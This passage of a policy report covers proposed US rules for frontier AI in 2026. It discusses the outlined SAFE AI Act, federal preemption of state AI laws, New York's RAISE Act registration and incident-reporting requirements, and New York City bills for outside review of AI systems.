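The new majority may still be unable to pass a strict law. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto. He writes for the Cato Institute and favours light regulation, so this conclusion suits him, but the arithmetic supports it, since an override takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

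On November 19, Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act with Sara Jacobs, another Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. The bill goes much further than the accord. It would require frontier AI companies to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and let outsiders check their work. The government could impose civil penalties and stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

Much of this appeared earlier in SB 1047, SB 53 and the article Kokotajlo and Ball wrote together in 2024. The Center for AI Policy's draft of the same year also included emergency powers. The overlap is the best sign so far that years of preparation affected a federal text, but the sponsors may simply have copied California, and they haven't yet introduced the bill.

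The outline would also let states pass stricter rules, which other drafts would not. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The September Senate draft would also override state laws. For the writers, a weak federal law that cancelled SB 53 could be worse than no federal law.

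States moved faster than Congress. In September, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced that AI companies would have to register with the state from November and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The legislature had passed the law behind these rules, the RAISE Act, in 2025, so New York already had rules to apply when the crisis came. Mowshowitz thinks preparation should work this way.

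New York City's council is considering bills that would require outside experts to review AI systems before companies sell or deploy them in the city, and would require every system to have an emergency stop. The fine would be $25,000, a very small amount for a large AI company.

The SAFE AI Act could provide a better test of influence than anything that happened in September. Beyer says its drafters are still taking suggestions from "experts and safety leaders", and the outline shows what they intended before those suggestions arrived. Once they publish the full text, anyone can compare it with the outline and look for changes that a writer or think tank publicly requested in between. An aide would still have to confirm where each change came from.
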